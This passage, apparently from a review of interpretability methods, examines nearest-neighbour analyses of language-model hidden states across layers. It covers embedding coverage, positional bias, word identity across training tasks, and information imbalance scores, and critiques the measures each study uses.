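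These figures weaken the case that recurrence makes neighbours more similar in syntax. The recurrent model's lead over the transformer comes entirely from its forward layer, which reads left to right. The backward layer is equally recurrent, but its tree precision is slightly below the transformer's.

English word order may explain this. In "long penalty shots", the forward layer has already processed "long penalty" when it reaches "shots", but the backward layer has processed only the words that follow. The forward state therefore has more information about the noun's phrase. A verb's objects usually come after it, so the backward layer should do better for verbs. Tree scores for separate word classes would test this explanation, but Ghader reports only the average for English.

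Ghader and Monz also found that the forward layer's embedding coverage falls towards the end of the sentence. They suggest that the layer loses more of each word's embedding as it accumulates context. Accumulation does not fully explain the results, because the backward layer's coverage stays almost constant except at the very beginning of the sentence. If accumulation were the only cause, that coverage would fall steadily towards the start, where the backward layer has processed the most words.

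The two halves need not contribute equally to the joined state's neighbours. Write $f$ and $b$ for the halves of one state $h$, and $f'$ and $b'$ for those of another state $h'$. Then

$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f'\rVert \cos(f,f') + \lVert b\rVert\,\lVert b'\rVert \cos(b,b')}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert} .$$

The cosine between two joined states is the plain average of the forward and backward cosines if all the halves have the same length. If the forward halves are longer, the forward cosine counts for more. The joined state's tree precision is close to the forward layer's, but its embedding coverage is halfway between those of the forward and backward layers, so these scores alone are not enough to determine the weighting. Ghader and Monz do not report the lengths.

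### How close the neighbours are

In the joined states, both kinds of coverage rise over roughly the first five positions in the sentence and then fall. Coverage doesn't fall this way in the transformer, which Ghader and Monz take to confirm that recurrence lowers coverage. However, later positions exist only in longer sentences, so the fall could partly reflect sentence length.

To study position further, they measured how concentrated the neighbours are around each hidden state. With $x_k$ as the cosine similarity of the $k$-th neighbour, their measure is

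$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-x_k)^2 .$$

They call this the variance of the neighbours' distances, but it is the mean squared cosine distance. A variance measures how far values lie from their own average. With $d_k = 1-x_k$ and $\bar d$ as the average distance,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (d_k-\bar d)^2 + \bar d^{\,2} ,$$

where only the first term is the variance. Ten neighbours all at distance 0.3 score 0.09, although their variance is zero. Five neighbours at 0.1 and five at 0.3 have a variance of 0.01 but score only 0.05, so the measure rates them as more concentrated.

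Despite its name, $v$ indicates how near the neighbours are. In the recurrent model, $v$ is lower near both ends of the sentence than in the middle, so words near the ends tend to have closer neighbours. The transformer does not show this pattern. Ghader and Monz suggest that word meaning may matter less near the ends of sentences in the recurrent model. Closeness alone cannot show this, because neighbours can be close for other reasons. For example, if many sentences open with the same stock phrase, its words will have very close neighbours that match in meaning as well as position.

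### Neighbours from the same part of the sentence

While looking through neighbour lists, Ghader noticed signs that the hidden states encode position. To test this, Ghader divided every sentence into ten equal parts and assigned the token at index $j$ in a sentence of length $l$ to bin

$$\left\lfloor \frac{10\,j}{l} \right\rfloor .$$

Counting tokens from zero gives bins numbered 0 to 9. For example, the first two tokens of a 20-token sentence are in bin 0. For the words in each bin, Ghader counted how many neighbours came from each of the ten bins and fitted a normal distribution to the counts.

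In both English and German, a word's neighbours tended to come from positions in their own sentences similar to the word's position in its sentence. The fitted distributions were narrowest near the beginning and end of the sentence, which Ghader interprets as a stronger positional bias there. Ghader also acknowledges that some neighbours of words near either end are similar to them only in position, not in meaning or syntax.

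The edge of the sentence would cause part of the narrowing even if the bias were equally strong everywhere. Suppose that neighbours always come in equal numbers from all bins within two steps of the word's own bin. A word in bin 5 then has neighbours in bins 3 to 7, and their positions have a variance of 2. A word in bin 0 can have neighbours only in bins 0 to 2, which reduces the variance to 2/3.

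Neighbours may also share a position because some words tend to occur in particular places. "Firstly" usually appears near the start of a sentence, so neighbours that are also "firstly" would usually be there too, even if the encoder ignored position. A useful baseline would replace each neighbour with a random occurrence of the same word and repeat the bin counts. Ghader does not report this baseline.

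The captions of the main plots give the language pair but not the model. The plots probably show the recurrent encoder, because Ghader introduces them to explain its behaviour near sentence borders and discusses the result in terms of recurrent networks. The thesis's conclusion lists positional bias among the measures used to compare the two designs, but no plot of it is labelled as the transformer's, so the finding should not be extended to transformers.

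A separate plot of the recurrent encoder's forward and backward layers shows almost no positional bias in the forward layer, so most of the bias comes from the backward layer. Ghader notes that the backward layer also has higher WordNet coverage and concludes that positional bias "is related to learning lexical semantics".

That inference rests on two layers of one model, and the layers differ in many ways, including reading direction. It also fits poorly with the thesis's other results. Ghader writes that position dominates word meaning near the borders, so the bias is strongest where word meaning has the least influence. The transformer has far higher WordNet coverage than the backward layer, but its neighbours are not unusually close near the borders. The transformer may still have a positional bias, but this result shows no sign of the strong one that the inference would predict.

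Ghader also interprets the wide spread of positions among the forward layer's neighbours as evidence that this layer uses a wider context. But these are the neighbours' positions in their own sentences, and they don't show how many surrounding words influenced the hidden state. A network that ignored context completely could also have neighbours from every part of the sentence.

A better test of the link with meaning would compare occurrences within the backward layer. If there is such a link, hidden states with more WordNet relatives among their neighbours should also have more neighbours from their own bin, even among words at the same position.

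## How the training task changes what neighbours share

Ghader and Monz compared two architectures trained on one task. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) instead trained one architecture on three tasks and followed the neighbours of its hidden states through every layer.

### One architecture, three tasks

The first task is translation, where the analysis again covers only the encoder. The second is next-word prediction, where the model predicts each word from the words before it. The third is masked-word prediction, where the model fills in missing words from the context on both sides. The training procedure for this task selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and some with a random token, and leaves the rest of the selected tokens unchanged. The model must then predict the original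 tokens.

All three models were six-layer transformers with 512 dimensions. They started from the same random weights and took the same English text as input, the source side of 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. Voita and colleagues repeated the experiments with other starting weights and with up to 38 million English-French pairs, and found the same patterns.

The task also determines which words a model can use. The next-word model can use only earlier words, while the translation and masked-word models can use the whole sentence. The next-word model may therefore differ from the others partly because it has less context, and not only because of what it predicts. Voita and colleagues offer both explanations for their finding that translation and masked-word states resemble each other more than either resembles next-word states. Testing a translation encoder restricted to earlier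 words would help separate these explanations.

### Scoring neighbours by a shared property

Voita and colleagues picked 100 word types at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. At every layer, they found the nearest neighbours of each occurrence and calculated the share that had the same value of some property. With $O$ as the set of occurrences, $N_\ell(o)$ as the neighbour list of occurrence $o$ at layer $\ell$, and $p$ as the property, the score is

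$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \frac{|\{n \in N_\ell(o) : p(n) = p(o)\}|}{|N_\ell(o)|} .$$

They used this score for word identity, for the words immediately to the left and right, and for grammatical category. The categories were supertags from combinatory categorial grammar, which specify what a word combines with on each side. The tag of "sees" in "she sees him", for example, specifies a noun phrase on each side. For position, they instead used the average gap in sentence position between an occurrence and its five nearest neighbours.

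This score needs only one set of neighbour lists, unlike embedding coverage, or information imbalance, which compares the rankings in two spaces. As with a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. Neighbours will often share a common grammatical category by chance, so the rise and fall of a curve is more informative than its height.

### Embedding neighbours as distractors

Voita and colleagues tested how well hidden states preserve a word's identity, using words the model was likely to confuse to make the test harder than it would be with random words. For each test word, they collected 1,000 occurrences of it and 9,000 occurrences of the ten closest words in the model's embedding table. For "is", these would include "are", "was" and "were". The researchers then counted how many of each test occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. Neighbours chosen at random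 would match about 10% of the time, because 999 of the other 9,999 vectors belong to the test word.

This test counts a word's embedding neighbours as misses, whereas embedding coverage counts them as hits. Suppose the ten neighbours of an occurrence of "is" are six more occurrences of "is", three of "are" and one of "was". The identity score is 60%, and embedding coverage is 40% if same-word neighbours count as misses. If a later layer separated "is" from the other words completely, identity would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to zero. Low embedding coverage can therefore result from a model keeping a word's occurrences close together rather than losing the word's identity. The test also avoids the ambiguity in Ghader and Monz's scores, because it counts same-word neighbours as hits by definition.

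The distractors come from each model's own embedding table, so the test may be harder for one model than for another. Each model's distractors stay the same at every layer, so the shape of its curve is safer to interpret than differences in height between models. The curves also cover only common words. In a separate analysis, Voita and colleagues found that frequent tokens change more between layers than rare ones in the translation and next-word models, so the hidden states may lose less information about the identity of rarer words.

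### What fades and what returns

The identity score falls from the bottom layer to the top in the next-word model and, much less steeply, in the translation encoder. In the masked-word model, it falls at first and then recovers in the top layers. Voita and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model uses its top-layer states. The next-word model uses the state at "is" to predict the following word, for which the difference between "is" and "was" may matter little. The translation decoder still needs information about which word to translate. The masked-word model has to output the word at the same position, so its top-layer states need to separate "is" from "was" again.

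A two-dimensional plot of "is", "are", "was" and "were" illustrates the difference. Their occurrences mix more and more in the next-word model, and to a lesser extent in the translation encoder. For the masked-word model, Voita and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens. The masked occurrences form a separate cluster in the first layer, then separate by original word in higher layers. The mask symbol is the same for every word, so the model must have inferred the original words from context.

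In the translation model, occurrences of "it" remain visibly ordered by their place in the sentence even in the top layer, while the next-word and masked-word models gradually lose this order. This is better evidence of positional bias in a translation transformer than Ghader's plots, which probably show only the recurrent encoder. Voita (2019) explains in *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that the search for neighbours covered only occurrences of the same word, so the result can't come from words like "firstly" that usually appear in one part of a sentence. It could still partly reflect grammar, because "it" is more often a subject near the start of a sentence and an object further on.

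The scores for context also vary with the training task. In the next-word model, neighbours in higher layers share the previous word less often and the following word more often. The left-context part of the supertag becomes more important and then less so, while the right-context part develops. In the masked-word model, agreement on adjacent words peaks at the second layer, and agreement on the supertag weakens in the upper layers. In the translation encoder, hidden states still cluster by supertag in the upper layers.

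These results limit how far Ghader and Monz's comparison applies. They measured only the top layer, where a translation encoder still keeps much of a word's identity. If the same transformer were trained to predict the next word, its top layer would probably keep less of that identity, so their high coverage scores describe transformers trained to translate rather than transformers in general.

### A cross-check that also depends on distance

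Voita and colleagues had already obtained nearly the same identity curves with another method, an estimate of mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a word $W$ and its hidden state $H$,

$$I(W;H) = \mathcal{H}(W) - \mathcal{H}(W \mid H),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(W)$ is the uncertainty about the word and $\mathcal{H}(W \mid H)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Estimating this directly from 512-dimensional vectors is very difficult. Voita and colleagues instead gathered 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their hidden states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. They then computed the mutual information between the word and the cluster number.

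The researchers take the match between the two sets of curves as support for their interpretation. But both measures depend on which vectors lie close together. The estimate is high when each cluster contains mostly one word, and the neighbour score is high when each neighbourhood does.

A small example shows how both can go wrong. Suppose "is" and "are" each occur once in each of two contexts, and each hidden state has a word coordinate and a context coordinate. The word coordinate is 0 for "is" and 3 for "are". The context coordinate is 0 for one context and 1 for the other. A middle layer multiplies the context coordinate by ten, and an upper layer then multiplies the word coordinate by ten.

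| Layer | Distance to same word, other context | Distance to other word, same context | Same-word share ($k=1$) | Estimate from two clusters | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 3 | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Middle | 10 | 3 | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Upper | 10 | 30 | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first coordinate identifies the word at every layer, so the hidden state never loses the word's identity. Both methods show the identity disappearing and then returning because, in some layers, the distance between contexts becomes larger than the distance between words.

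Something similar probably happens in real models. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the true mutual information between a network's input and a hidden layer is "vacuous" if the network involves no randomness. It also finds that an earlier estimate, which sorted activations into bins, measured clustering. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out that such estimates depend on the size of the bins. An estimate based on clusters likewise depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster, it is zero at every layer, and with a separate cluster for every vector, it reaches its maximum at every layer.

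The agreement still has some value. A cluster holds 500 occurrences on average, and the estimate uses ten times as many word types and no chosen distractors, so the curves do not depend on one small set of words or one neighbourhood size. The curves track how strongly word identity determines the distances between hidden states.

Voita and colleagues obtained firmer evidence about prediction by selecting tokens that the masking procedure had replaced with random words, so that the input differed from the word to predict. At successively higher layers of the masked-word model, the clusters matched the input word less and the target word more. The target was absent from that position in the input, so the model must have inferred it from context. For ordinary words, it is harder to tell where the returning information about identity comes from, because the hidden state may have held it all along.

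### The same curves in current language models

Current next-word models also show identity fading, but in later layers. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured the share of same-word neighbours for nouns in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Each test divided 10,000 hidden states equally among a set number of nouns. The share stayed close to 100% in the early and middle layers. In the tests with the most nouns, it then fell to between 20% and 40% by the final layers, still far above chance.

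Their test is easier than the 2019 one in one respect, because the other nouns are a broad sample rather than the closest words in the embedding table. With those closest words as distractors, the fall might begin earlier. But the steep fall in the largest tests partly reflects how hard those tests are. With 5,000 nouns, each noun occurs only twice, so a hidden state counts as correct only if its nearest neighbour is the one match among 9,999 candidates.

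*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds that the first layer of next-word transformers sharply rotates hidden states away from the input embeddings and towards predictions of the next token. This is compatible with the late fall because, as in the toy language, a rotation changes the results of a direct search but not the neighbour lists among hidden states.

In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) report an apparent loss much earlier in the network. They ran a model with about a billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differed in one token, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". The Euclidean distance between the two tokens' hidden states stayed near zero until the last few layers. They argue that once the middle layers erase such a distinction, it is "permanently lost". Their result rules this out for the pairs that separate again. The model draws context only from earlier words,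 which are identical in both sentences, so any difference in the last layers must have grown from one already present in the middle layers. The distances may also be small because the vectors are short. Showing that the model confuses two words would require comparing the distance between them with the distance between occurrences of the same word.

There is less evidence that identity returns in masked-word models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on 25 models to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In this table, BERT is a masked-word model, and the other three models predict the next word.

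| Depth | BERT-Base | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 86% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| One quarter | 77% | 74% | 82% | 79% |
| Half | 67% | 67% | 69% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 62% | 79% | 82% |
| Top | 51% | 53% | 73% | 75% |

In BERT, a probe's accuracy at predicting a word's base form falls all the way to the top layer. The only clear dip and recovery is in Gemma, a next-word model, which is the opposite of what the 2019 curves would predict. Base forms are not quite the same as word identity, since "walk" and "walked" share one. But Li and Subramani also trained control probes to predict a random label for each word form, which a probe can do only by recognising the form. Subtracting their selectivity scores from the accuracies shows that the control probe's accuracy on BERT-Base falls from 76% at the bottom layer to 41% at the top, again without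 a recovery. A linear probe and a neighbour list can disagree, so this does not refute the 2019 result, but it suggests that word identity may not return near the top of all masked-word models.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, did find a fall and rise in RoBERTa, another masked-word model. They used the LogitLens to obtain ten vocabulary entries for each hidden state and counted how many were real words. The share was high at first, dropped in the middle layers and then recovered, whereas the next-word models GPT-2 and Pythia had differently shaped curves. The RoBERTa curve resembles the 2019 one, but it doesn't measure how well the input word is preserved, because they took the hidden states at a mask symbol added to the end of an unfinished sentence, where there was no input word.

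None of these comparisons between current models holds architecture and data fixed, and a model's earlier training can also matter. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to restore whole corrupted sequences, a task related to masked-word prediction, in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. In LLaDA, which learned this task from scratch, hidden states barely change direction from one early layer to the next. Dream-7B was trained on the same task starting from the weights of Qwen2.5, a next-word model, and its hidden states still change from layer to layer in a pattern close to Qwen2.5's. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that temporarily switching a masked-word model to next-word prediction changes it lastingly, mostly in its lower layers.

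In 2019, Voita and colleagues suggested that masked-word prediction might prepare models better for other tasks, because next-word states represent neither the current word nor the future well. Such mixed training has since superseded that conclusion. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compared models of equal architecture and size and found that next-word training followed by masked-word training was a data-efficient way to build strong text representations. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of masked-word and next-word models with the same architecture, data and training recipe, which allow a closer repeat of the 2019 experiment. Running the identity test on those pairs, with distractors, would show whether the return of word identity in the top layers still depends on the training task.

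## Ranking neighbours from layer to layer

Information imbalance takes account of how far a neighbour falls in the ranking, whereas embedding coverage depends only on whether it stays on the list. Information imbalance compares two sets of vectors for the same items, such as the hidden states at two layers, and needs no dictionary or grammatical labels. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, where they applied it to Covid-19 policies and the arrangement of atoms in materials. Researchers have since used it to follow neighbourhoods through the layers of language models.

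### Calculating the score

Take $N$ items, each with one vector in space A and another in space B. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in A. Then rank all the other items by their distance from it in B, and note the neighbour's place in that order. The information imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks multiplied by $2/N$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \rangle .$$

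Here $r^A$ and $r^B$ are ranks in the two spaces, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all items.

With $N = 10$, each item has nine possible neighbours. If every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B, all the ranks are 1 and the score is 0.2. If half of the neighbours stay first and the other half drop to second, the average rank is 1.5 and the score is 0.3. If the two spaces are unrelated, every rank from 1 to 9 is equally likely, so the average is about 5 and the score about 1.

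The factor $2/N$ sets the chance level at 1 for any number of items, because the average of the ranks from 1 to $N-1$ is $N/2$. Low scores mean well-preserved neighbours. The minimum is $2/N$, or 0.0002 for 10,000 items. Some researchers count ranks from zero, as in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), so that perfect preservation scores exactly zero. Scores can exceed 1 if nearest neighbours in A tend to be unusually far apart in B.

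In the toy language, the score from embeddings to hidden states uses these ranks:

| Word | Nearest neighbour by embedding | That neighbour's rank by hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| wug | fep | 4 |
| dax | wug | 1 |
| fep | wug | 3 |
| blick | fep | 1 |
| toma | dax | 3 |
| zib | blick | 5 |

The ranks average 17/6, and multiplying this by 2/6 gives 0.94, which is close to the chance level. The toy language's embedding coverage of 42% was also close to its chance level of 40%.

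The score uses only each item's nearest neighbour in space A, so when two neighbours are almost equally near, a tiny difference decides which one counts. *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026) uses 50 neighbours instead. With $k$ neighbours, the minimum score rises to $(k+1)/N$, because even perfectly preserved neighbours have ranks from 1 to $k$. The number of neighbours may matter little when a study averages over thousands of items. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared translated sentences layer by layer and found that information imbalance gave results consistent with the overlap between lists of several neighbours.

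### What the direction means

Two houses that are close together on a map also have similar longitudes, but two houses with the same longitude can be hundreds of kilometres apart. The information imbalance from map position to longitude is therefore low, while the score from longitude to map position is higher. Glielmo and colleagues use both directions to distinguish four relationships:

| $\Delta(A \to B)$ | $\Delta(B \to A)$ | Relationship |
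|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The spaces have equivalent neighbourhoods |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The spaces are independent |
| Low | High | A predicts B, but B does not predict A |
| Intermediate | About the same | Each space partly predicts the other |

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text*, checked the direction on artificial data. They drew 2,500 vectors $X$ with ten independent, normally distributed components and transformed each one into

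$$Y = BX + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They varied the rank of the matrix $B$, the number of independent directions that survive the transformation, from one to ten. At rank one, $B$ squashes all ten dimensions onto a line. Nearby $X$ vectors then usually have nearby $Y$ vectors, but nearby $Y$ vectors can come from $X$ vectors that differ along a direction $B$ has removed.

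As expected, the score from $X$ to $Y$ was clearly lower than the score from $Y$ to $X$. Neighbour overlap followed the overall loss of similarity, but it is the same in both directions, so it could not show which space predicted the other better. Another test compared a vector of 100 components with a shorter vector containing only some of them. Information imbalance was more sensitive when the two shared few components, and neighbour overlap was more sensitive when they shared most.

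Stretching or squeezing a space can change which vectors are nearest without removing information, so a difference between the two directions does not prove that one space has lost any. Acevedo and colleagues link information imbalance mathematically to mutual information, but the link applies to the distance ranks in the two spaces, not to the vectors themselves.

### Each layer against the first, next and last

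In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used the score to find where language models reorganise their neighbourhoods. They studied five next-word prediction models with 32 layers each: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B. The inputs were 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of texts. The researchers represented each sequence at each layer by the hidden state of its last token, and ranked neighbours by Euclidean distance among 10,000 sequences at a time.

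They compared these scores with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which vectors vary locally. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space. Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from the distances to neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour is about $2^{1/d}$ times the distance to the $k$-th. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty.

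The hidden states had 4,096 dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension was in the tens. This dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model. In most models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the intrinsic dimension stayed low across all layers, so the peak seems to depend on meaningful language.

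The score from each layer to the first layer generally rose with depth and had a local peak near the peak in intrinsic dimension, although the pattern was less clear in OLMo. Sequences that were nearest neighbours in these middle layers were often far apart in the first layer. The score from each layer to the last generally fell with depth, with no clear relation to intrinsic dimension. The researchers also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer could predict with a score of 0.1 or less, and this count dipped at the peak in intrinsic dimension.

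A score of 0.1 allows more change in neighbours than it appears to. With 10,000 sequences, it corresponds to an average rank of 500. That average could arise if nine in ten sequences kept the same nearest neighbour and the rest got random ones, or if nearly every nearest neighbour fell to around 500th place. In the second case, the two layers' lists of ten nearest neighbours would probably have almost nothing in common. The median rank, or the share of nearest neighbours that stay first, would distinguish the two cases.

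Cheng and colleagues conclude that the layers at the peak "no longer contain" the information in the initial representation. Neighbour ranks alone cannot establish this. The same study's probes are better evidence, because a probe can detect information encoded along a direction that hardly affects distances. Through the peak, probes became worse at identifying which words a sentence contained and how long it was. Probes for swapped words and for implausible orders of events reached their best accuracy, or close to it, in the same layers. Accuracy on individual words tended to recover in later layers, possibly because attention can copy that information to the last token again from earlier tokens.

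According to a footnote, this study takes its first-layer vectors after an attention step and a further processing step, so even these include some context. Vectors taken from the embedding table instead would have been the same for all sequences ending in "the".

The choice of vector can also change which layers look predictive. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a sentence's tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B instead of using the last token's state. The middle layers predicted the other layers well, and about equally well in both directions. The last layers predicted the early layers much better than the reverse. An average includes every word at every layer, whereas the last token's state in the first layers probably reflects mostly that token. This may be why the middle layers seemed further from the input in Cheng and colleagues' study.

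### Function words and content words

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, applied the score to individual words. They asked whether function words such as "the", "she" and "of", which mainly express relations between other words, change neighbours differently from content words such as nouns and verbs.

The researchers used 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words from the Pile, with an average of 1,218 word vectors per document. A tagging program assigned parts of speech, and the analysis covered the eight most frequent classes apart from punctuation. Of the four models, ModernBERT and BigBird are masked-word models, and Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B are next-word models. The researchers call the two types encoders and decoders, respectively.

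For each token in a document, the researchers found its nearest neighbour at one layer and then that neighbour's rank at another. They averaged the ranks separately for each part of speech. With $S_p$ as the tokens of class $p$, $j^A(i)$ as the nearest neighbour of token $i$ at layer $A$, and $N$ as the number of tokens in the document, the score is

$$\Delta_p(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_p|}\sum_{i \in S_p} r^B\big(i, j^A(i)\big) .$$

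The neighbours must come from the same document but can belong to any class, so the score can reflect a determiner, such as "the", moving away from other determiners and towards its noun. The researchers calculated scores between each layer and both the first and last layers, then averaged them over the documents.

In the encoders, the neighbourhoods of function words remained the most predictive of the first layer, but in the middle layers of the decoders they were the least predictive. Proper nouns had low scores throughout, so their neighbourhoods changed comparatively little. The encoder result is relative to other word classes, so function words did not necessarily keep all their early neighbours. Scores against the first layer rose almost immediately in the encoders, and determiners in ModernBERT changed neighbours abruptly around layer 16.

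Vallisa and colleagues attribute the reversal to reading direction. They argue that an encoder can use the noun after "the" from the start, while a decoder can relate the two only once it has processed the noun. But a decoder's hidden state at "the" cannot draw on the following noun at any layer, because attention cannot reach later tokens. The researchers cite this same fact to explain why they left decoders out of another experiment. A more likely explanation is that the state at "the" has to help predict the next word. In Voita and colleagues' next-word model, neighbours in higher layers also had the same following word more often and the same previous word less often.

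The researchers also correlated these scores with intrinsic dimension, again calculated for each part of speech. They used the scores relative to the last layer for encoders and the first layer for decoders. They found many significant correlations in the encoders, but the different reference layers make it hard to tell whether encoders and decoders really differ.

### The first layer, ties and repeated words

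Vallisa and colleagues don't make clear whether the first layer in their study is the embedding table. They call it "layer 1" and the "input layer", and they describe a token's neighbours there as the ones it had at the input, but they don't say whether the layer's vectors are taken before or after the first round of attention. If they are taken after, the vectors in an encoder's first layer already include context from both sides, and the scores don't measure how many of its embedding neighbours a token keeps.

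The answer also affects how the score handles ties. In an embedding table, all occurrences of "the" are at distance zero from one another. The study's formula counts only tokens that are strictly closer, which gives every other "the" a rank of 1. Any "the" whose nearest neighbour at a later layer is another "the" would then get a perfect score, but a noun that occurs only once could not get one through such ties.

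Function words would have this advantage in both kinds of model because they repeat often. It could explain part of the encoder result, but it would work against the decoder result, where function words lose their early neighbours. The decoder finding is therefore more secure.

Other tie-breaking rules can give different scores. In the toy language, the hidden state of "fep" is equally close to "dax" and "blick". The score from hidden states to embeddings is 1.00 if "dax" counts as the nearest neighbour and 0.94 if "blick" does. A single tie changes the score noticeably because the language has only six words.

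Repeated words can lower the score even without ties. Suppose a document of 1,200 tokens contains 61 occurrences of "the", which stay close together at two layers but are randomly rearranged within their group. The nearest neighbour of each occurrence is another "the", whose rank at the other layer can be anything from 1 to 60. The average rank is 30.5, so the score is about 0.05, far below the chance level of 1. This low score could be mistaken for evidence that the neighbourhoods were preserved, when only the grouping by word was. As with embedding coverage, recalculating the scores without same-word neighbours would show how much repeated words affect them.

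### Predicting a word's class from its neighbours

Vallisa and colleagues next tested whether these measurements could identify function words. They took 10,000 random tokens from other, shorter documents and recorded each token's neighbour ranks and local intrinsic dimension at every layer of the four models. They left out proper nouns and trained a logistic classifier on 80% of the tokens to separate determiners, pronouns and prepositions from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They repeated the procedure 20 times.

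| Measurements used, all four models | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour ranks and intrinsic dimension | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| Intrinsic dimension only | 0.850 | 0.793 |
| Neighbour ranks only | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| Shuffled measurements | 0.593 | 0.389 |

F1 combines precision (the share of words labelled as function words that are function words) with recall (the share of function words that the classifier labels as such). The paper's text gives an F1 of 0.878, but its results table lists 0.878 as the accuracy and 0.830 as the F1.

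The shuffled control is a weak baseline. The published precision and recall imply that roughly 37% of the words were function words, so a classifier that always answered "content word" would be right about 63% of the time. The combined measurements still give far higher accuracy. Identifying which of seven parts of speech a word belonged to was harder, with an accuracy of 0.529, compared with 0.171 for shuffled measurements.

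Neighbour ranks were much less useful in some models than in others. On their own, they gave an accuracy of 0.785 for ModernBERT, 0.726 for Llama and 0.676 for BigBird. For Gemma they gave 0.603, slightly below the 0.616 from shuffled measurements of all its layers. Intrinsic dimension alone gave 0.802 for Gemma, so it accounted for nearly all of the success with that model.

The researchers conclude that a word's neighbourhood geometry encodes its grammatical role independently of which word it is. However, the classifier may partly be detecting repetition. Function words occur many times in a document, and the ranks and local distances both depend on how many copies of a word are nearby. A classifier trained only on how many times each word occurs in its document would test this, but the study doesn't include one. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the language model uses these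 features, a limitation that applies to probes in general.

A further experiment suggests what function words gain. At every layer of the two encoders, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the function words in each of 928 medical abstracts, did the same for the content words, and trained classifiers to predict the medical specialty from each average. Function words were much less informative than content words in the early layers, but almost as informative around layer 19. In ModernBERT, the gap narrowed as determiners moved away from their early neighbours. In BigBird, the gap closely followed the scores comparing each layer with the last for determiners, pronouns and prepositions. Both results fit the idea that function words take on meaning from the words around them, but they show only that the changes happen at similar layers. The reference layer also differs between the two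 models.

### Sentences that share only syntax or only meaning

These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text because grammatical class, frequency and topic vary together. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) instead used pairs of sentences designed to match in only one respect. They had chatbots generate about 2,100 short English sentences from 96 templates, each a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentence "We must carefully observe the rules" had a syntax twin with the same template but a different meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars", and a paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care".

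The comparison works on whole sets of pairs. The researchers found each original sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals, then checked how highly that neighbour's twin ranked among the twins. They did the same in the other direction and turned the two scores into one measure of similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\Delta(A \to B) + \Delta(B \to A)}{2} .$$

The similarity is about 0 for unrelated sets and close to 1 for sets with the same nearest neighbours. As expected, randomly re-pairing the sentences gave a similarity of about 0 at every layer.

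In DeepSeek-V3, syntax twins had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers concatenated the hidden states of the last six tokens. When they averaged the hidden states instead, which discards most of the word order, the similarity fell but stayed above 0.4. The similarity of paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the last layer. Averaging increased it, as one would expect for sentences that express the same meaning in a different order.

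The syntax result mainly shows that sentences with the same template cluster together. Each template has about 22 sentences, so if every nearest neighbour were a random sentence from the same template, the average rank would be about 11 and the similarity about 0.99. Shared function words may cause some of this clustering. All five sentences the paper prints for the template in the example above, including the original, have "the" before the final noun. The random pairing does not rule this out, because it separates sentences from both their templates and their typical function words at once. Varying the determiners within each template would be a stricter test.

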